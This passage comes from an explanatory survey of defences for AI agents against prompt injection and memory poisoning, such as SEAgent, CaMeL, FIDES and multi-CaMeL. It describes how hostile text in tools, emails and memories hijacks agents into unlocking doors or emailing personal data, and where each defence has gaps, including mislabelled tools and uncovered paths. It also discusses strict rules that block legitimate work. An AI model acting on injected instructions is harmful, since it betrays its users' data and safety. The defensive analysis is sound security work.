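| Object | Tools | Local, external or physical |
| Action | Tools | Read, write or execute |
| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate or high |
| Integrity | Tools, agents and databases | Trusted or unfiltered |
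| Privacy | Tools and databases | General or personal |

A tool's integrity label describes its output. A web search is unfiltered because anyone may have written the pages it returns.

Each policy has three lines. This one, slightly simplified, is for hostile text that arrives through a tool.

| Line | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deny | Block the call if the next two lines match |
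| Path | Tool A → * → tool B | Information has travelled from one tool to another through something in between |
| Rule | A is external and unfiltered; B writes or executes; B's sensitivity is moderate or high | A brings in unchecked outside text, and B can change something that matters |

In the phone example, A is the reading tool and B is the uninstall tool. Ji and colleagues wrote three more policies. One stops sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool. The other two stop unfiltered databases and unfiltered agents from reaching any tool above low sensitivity, even through another agent. The policy on unfiltered agents blocks the search agent that tried to open the front door.

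A policy can also allow a call or ask the user about it. SEAgent applies the most specific policy that matches the call. If none matches, it allows the call.

### A memory that can only quote

Keeping the graph indefinitely would cause false alarms, because it would link separate requests, such as a web search and a later request for a photo. But if SEAgent erased the graph and kept the conversation, a hostile instruction could remain without a record of its origin.

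SEAgent erases both after each round. Its memory module, SEMemory, keeps past requests and tool results in a separate store and labels each with a number and its source. When a new request arrives, a language model chooses the entries that seem relevant and returns only their numbers. Ordinary software then copies the original text into the agent's context and restores the links to its sources.

The model that searches the memory therefore can't turn "Lena says the supplier has changed banks" into "The supplier has changed banks". An attacker may influence which entries the model selects, but a hostile entry still comes back with its original source attached.

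### What SEAgent's tests measured

Attacks against SEAgent had a 0% success rate on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, office work and Slack, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.82% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates each tool. When the hostile text came from a database, attacks succeeded between 43% and 55% of the time if the text reached IsolateGPT's central planner, but never against SEAgent.

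Ji and colleagues measured ordinary performance on API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks. The table shows how often the agent made the correct tool calls and how often a defence wrongly flagged a harmless task.

| Tools needed | Correct, no defence | Correct, SEAgent | Correct, IsolateGPT | False alarms, SEAgent | False alarms, IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 53.95% | 0% | 5.26% |
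| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 37.32% | 0% | 18.31% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 37.25% | 5.13% | 5.88% |

In a test without SEMemory, SEAgent took about as long as the unprotected agent. In a second test with SEMemory on, the agent used about a third more tokens (the units of text a model processes), and its average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% without SEAgent. Ji and colleagues call the difference modest, but on tasks that needed two tools, correctness fell from 74.39% to 50%.

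SEMemory did better in longer conversations between several agents. It cut token use by 32% on travel tasks and 39% on mortgage tasks, and slightly more tasks succeeded. But the simulated tools in this test had no labels and the researchers did not enforce any policies, so the results don't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate work in a group of agents. The only evidence that SEAgent stops one agent from misusing another is the smart lock case.

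An attack success rate of 0% also means little without the number of tasks the agent can still do, since an agent that refuses everything scores 0% too. Ji and colleagues measured attacks on AgentDojo but ordinary performance on a different benchmark. Costa and colleagues measured both on AgentDojo and found that adding labels and strict rules to an ordinary agent cut its success on office tasks from 75% to 37%. SEAgent's policy against outside text is similar to those rules, so it might cause a comparable drop there.

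### How an attack could get past SEAgent

SEAgent's protection depends on correct labels. OpenAI's o1 model proposed them, and people corrected its mistakes. The model and the people agreed closely overall, scoring 0.95 where 1 is perfect, but only 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, o1 rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while people rated it moderate. With the lower label, the policy on outside text would not restrict the tool.

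Both false alarms on API-Bank occurred when the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real system. That would prevent the false alarms, but it would also let anyone who can edit an article influence those actions.

Some attacks might match none of SEAgent's four policies. The policy on outside text covers only external tools, and a tool that reads files on the user's own computer counts as local. In He and colleagues' attacks on coding agents, the hostile text was in project files. No policy clearly covers that route, so SEAgent would allow the call by default. SEAgent's labels are also fixed, so if an agent copies a stranger's text into a trusted database, the text is treated as trusted when it is read back.

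The published matching procedure may also miss some indirect routes. It compares a policy only with paths of the same length, which would make the asterisk stand for exactly one component. The phone example has two agents between the tools, so the policy would not match it unless the asterisk can cover both. Ji and colleagues clearly intend their policies to cover indirect routes, but anyone who builds the system from the published procedure would need to check that the asterisk can match more than one component.

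The benchmark attacks were not designed to beat SEAgent. Better wording would not help an attacker much, because the policies don't depend on wording. An attacker who knew the policies would instead look for a wrong label or a path they don't cover, and the benchmarks don't test for that.

### Making the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. Software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

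Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. Hostile text in the notes could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a second email, because the program was fully written before either model saw the notes.

Ji and colleagues object that fixing the order of actions does not protect an action's argument when it is taken from untrusted text. Their example is the smart-home test described earlier, in which an attacker's ID replaced the daughter's.

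*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which two of CaMeL's designers co-wrote, states that separating the models does not prevent such attacks and that policies on data have to address them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes these policies as small functions that inspect a tool call and its arguments and allow or refuse the call. A policy for the front door could refuse any ID that came from an outsider's message.

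Ji and colleagues don't mention such a policy in their test, so the test shows the limits of a fixed plan but not necessarily of CaMeL as a whole. But the policy would also refuse the daughter's real ID, as would Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's rule. SEAgent would block both IDs too if the message tool were labeled external and unfiltered.

Sometimes the user asks for the risky behaviour, as in an AgentDojo task where the agent must make a payment according to instructions in a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that CaMeL's designers excluded this case from the attacks they aimed to stop. In the paper's rerun of CaMeL without policies, the planner twice answered such a request with a program that would carry out whatever the file said, which gave the attacker control again. In another category of attacks, 138 of 141 succeeded on one model with policies off. With policies on, every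 attack failed, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks.

### Letting the planner see only a yes or no

Many tasks can't be planned completely in advance. A user might ask an agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. The planner needs information from the emails to decide whether to create the event.

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time but hides untrusted text from the planner. The planner receives a name for each hidden value and can pass that name to a tool. A policy can then require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the message body.

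For the calendar task, a separate model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. The planner receives this answer, which is too short to carry a hostile instruction. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. A stranger could still add a false meeting to the calendar, but could not make the agent send the user's files anywhere.

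Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, labels and policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

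Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With them, none succeeded against either system, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark scored incorrectly. Hiding untrusted text recovered much of the lost performance except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the hidden values badly. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. The version they tested did not restrict answers to yes or no, so the results do not measure that part of the design.

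The labels in this test also matched the attacks exactly, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company has no list of the fields attackers will use. FIDES also doesn't stop attacks that change only text, such as an email that makes a summary come out empty.

### Keeping the labels at a handover

The experiment by He and colleagues left open whether a harness could keep labels accurate during a handover without making delegation useless. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that it can.

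The paper first showed that protecting each agent separately is not enough. Three agents, each with its own CaMeL, had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had put a request in the database to email the data elsewhere. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator passed on the summary, including the attacker's request, in its instructions to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the request as part of the user's instructions and added the email to its plan.

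Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each handover into two parts. The instruction may not contain anything that came from a tool. Everything else is passed as named values, which keep their labels and which the receiving planner can't read. The orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient. Software checks the separation, so the separation doesn't depend on the orchestrator's model working correctly.

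The researchers tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attack cases for each model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs did so at a handover.

These averages combine very different results for individual models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4.1 but never against an unprotected GPT-5.5. The benchmark's attacks are evidently too weak to test the newer model, and the researchers warn against taking its score as proof that it resists attacks in general.

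On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, these reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from planning without seeing the data, and keeping the labels at handovers adds little. The tests used no policies on data, so a wrong account number could still have passed through as a value.

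A fixed plan is harder to use for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write out branches for whatever might appear, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a new action but could influence which branch the agent took, for example with a fake cookie notice that led to a malicious site. Policies on data help little here because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

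### Keeping the origin of a memory

The simplest defence for memory is to give each user a separate store. SEAgent does this, and it would have stopped both Lena's note and MINJA. However, colleagues then can't share useful notes through the agent. Separate stores also don't stop an email from planting a false memory in its recipient's own store.

A memory needs a label showing where it came from, and the label has to survive when the system rewrites the memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that information about sources is usually the first thing lost when a system condenses many records into one. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that each claim in a summary should have no more authority than the least authoritative source supporting it. A fixed rule, with no model involved, then compares that authority with the risk of the action.

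Deciding what to do is harder when the origin of an instruction or memory is unclear. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) compares three rules on three models. Under the third rule, a memory stays bound to its original source through every change.

| Rule | Attack success after summarising | Attack success through a trusted tool | Legitimate actions allowed when origin was unclear |
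|---|---|---|---|
| Trust it | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| Distrust it | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Bind it to the original source | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The middle column covers hostile text that comes back as the output of a trusted tool. For example, an agent might copy a stranger's sentence into the company handbook and later read it there. Distrusting text of unclear origin doesn't help, because the handbook looks like a clear and trustworthy source. The designers tested their own system, so the perfect scores need independent confirmation.

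The same paper criticises *MemLineage* (2026), which signs a record of each memory's origin and checks that record before sensitive actions. The signature shows that nobody has altered the record, but MemLineage uses a model to decide which earlier memories influenced a new one. If an attacker can make that model miss the connection, MemLineage treats the new memory as trusted.

### When to check a memory, and when to remove it

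A system can check a memory before saving it. *MemSentry* (2026), for example, accepts each memory, quarantines it or sends it for review. This keeps out obvious attacks, but a note about a supplier's new bank account looks routine when it is saved and becomes dangerous only when a later payment relies on it. Checking at retrieval lets the system take the new request into account, though the check has to run every time a memory is retrieved.

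*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) runs checks whenever a system saves, retrieves or promotes a memory, or lets another agent reuse it. These checks reduced the harm from poisoned memories in tests with several agents. They rely on accurate records of where memories came from, and the paper acknowledges that forged records may get past them.

Expiry dates limit how long a false memory can do harm, but they also remove useful facts. *MemGuard* (2026) is more selective and retires memories that have become stale or that conflict with others. However, it is mainly meant to help agents complete tasks, and a false bank account number may not conflict with anything if the store doesn't contain the real one.

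Rollback restores the memory to an earlier state after someone discovers an attack. To avoid losing every legitimate memory saved since then, the system needs a record of which later memories came from the poisoned one, including copies like those Yang and colleagues found. A permanent history of changes would help find the copies, but *Always-On Agents* points out that it makes it hard to honour a user's deletion request.

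### Comparing memories with one another

*A-MemGuard* (2025) retrieves several related memories, works out the reasoning that each one leads to, and treats a memory as suspicious if its reasoning differs from the rest. It stores "lessons" from these cases separately, so that the agent doesn't repeat the same mistakes.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and slows the system by about 15%. These figures are second-hand, and the survey describes A-MemGuard as checking memories before they are saved, whereas other papers describe it as checking them at retrieval.

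The method works only if most of the related memories are accurate. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it fails when an attacker fills the store with consistent false entries, because the accurate memories then look like outliers. *MemForm* (2026) tested an adapted version that skips the check when it has only one record and so nothing to compare it with. If Lena's note were the only one about the supplier, that version would accept it unchecked.

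### A memory attack that adapts to the defence

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) is the most demanding test of memory defences so far. The attacker sends one email to someone who uses an email assistant, and the assistant reads the email and saves a hidden instruction it contains. The instruction stays inactive until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health, perhaps many sessions later. The assistant then emails the user's personal details to the attacker. The attacker has no access to the user's conversations but obtains information from them through the assistant's permission to send email.

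The researchers improved the attack separately for each defence. In each of up to 40 rounds, a model wrote eight versions of the email, software tried each one on the assistant, and another model scored the results and suggested changes. The attacker knew how the assistant and its memory worked but could not inspect the model's weights. The researchers then measured success in a separate environment, so an email that worked only in the practice conditions would not count.

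Without a defence, the attack succeeded up to 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini and up to 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 100 harmless sessions. An expiry rule would therefore have to remove memories quite quickly to help. Four defences based on standard security principles cut the success rate to 0–5% in most set-ups, and the strictest cut it to 0% in all of them.

How much usefulness the assistant lost depended on what the user wanted it to do. A strict rule may hardly affect someone who only asks for summaries, but it can make the assistant useless for someone whose tasks combine stored memories with outside email. Das and colleagues therefore report the loss by type of task instead of as a single average.

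### Detectors, people and enforced rules

Detection models flag text that resembles an attack. They are easy to add and usually don't block legitimate work, but an attacker can keep rewriting the text until it passes. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which adapted attacks defeated both trained detectors and language models used as judges. Attacks by He and colleagues also misled the models that reviewed each action.

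A model can also reduce the risk by choosing in advance which tools a task needs. In Costa and colleagues' tests, this cut successful attacks from 152 to 20, while no attacks succeeded under enforced rules. The attacks were not adapted to the defence, so 20 is probably an underestimate.

Enforced rules have had much less adaptive testing. *guardscope* (2026) found only one published adaptive test of a monitor that applies policies to an agent's actions. The monitor, Progent, withstood the test, but the researchers used a single attack template. The memory experiment by Das and colleagues is stronger evidence because a long search found no way past the strictest rule. An attacker can't defeat rules with better wording, but rules fail when a label is wrong or a policy is missing. A search that only rewrites an email won't find most of those flaws.

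The remaining option is to ask a person whether to allow the action. Approval fatigue is one risk, and Costa and colleagues warn that attackers can also manipulate the person who answers. All four of SEAgent's published policies block the action outright, so its tests don't measure how well people would decide.

When SEAgent requests the user's approval, it usefully shows the path the information took, which an ordinary approval request does not. But the user can also choose to always allow that pattern, which is risky because it creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the general rule. Unless the exception specifies the sender and the account, someone who approves an honest update from a supplier's email might also be approving a later hostile one.

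Origin labels could help with the division of work that South and colleagues suggest, because the system could use them to send a person only the sensitive actions that depend on an untrusted source. Each approval request also has to include something the person can check. For example, asking Omar "Pay the account number from Lena's note?" would give him a reason to phone the supplier, whereas he would learn nothing new from "Approve payment to supplier?"
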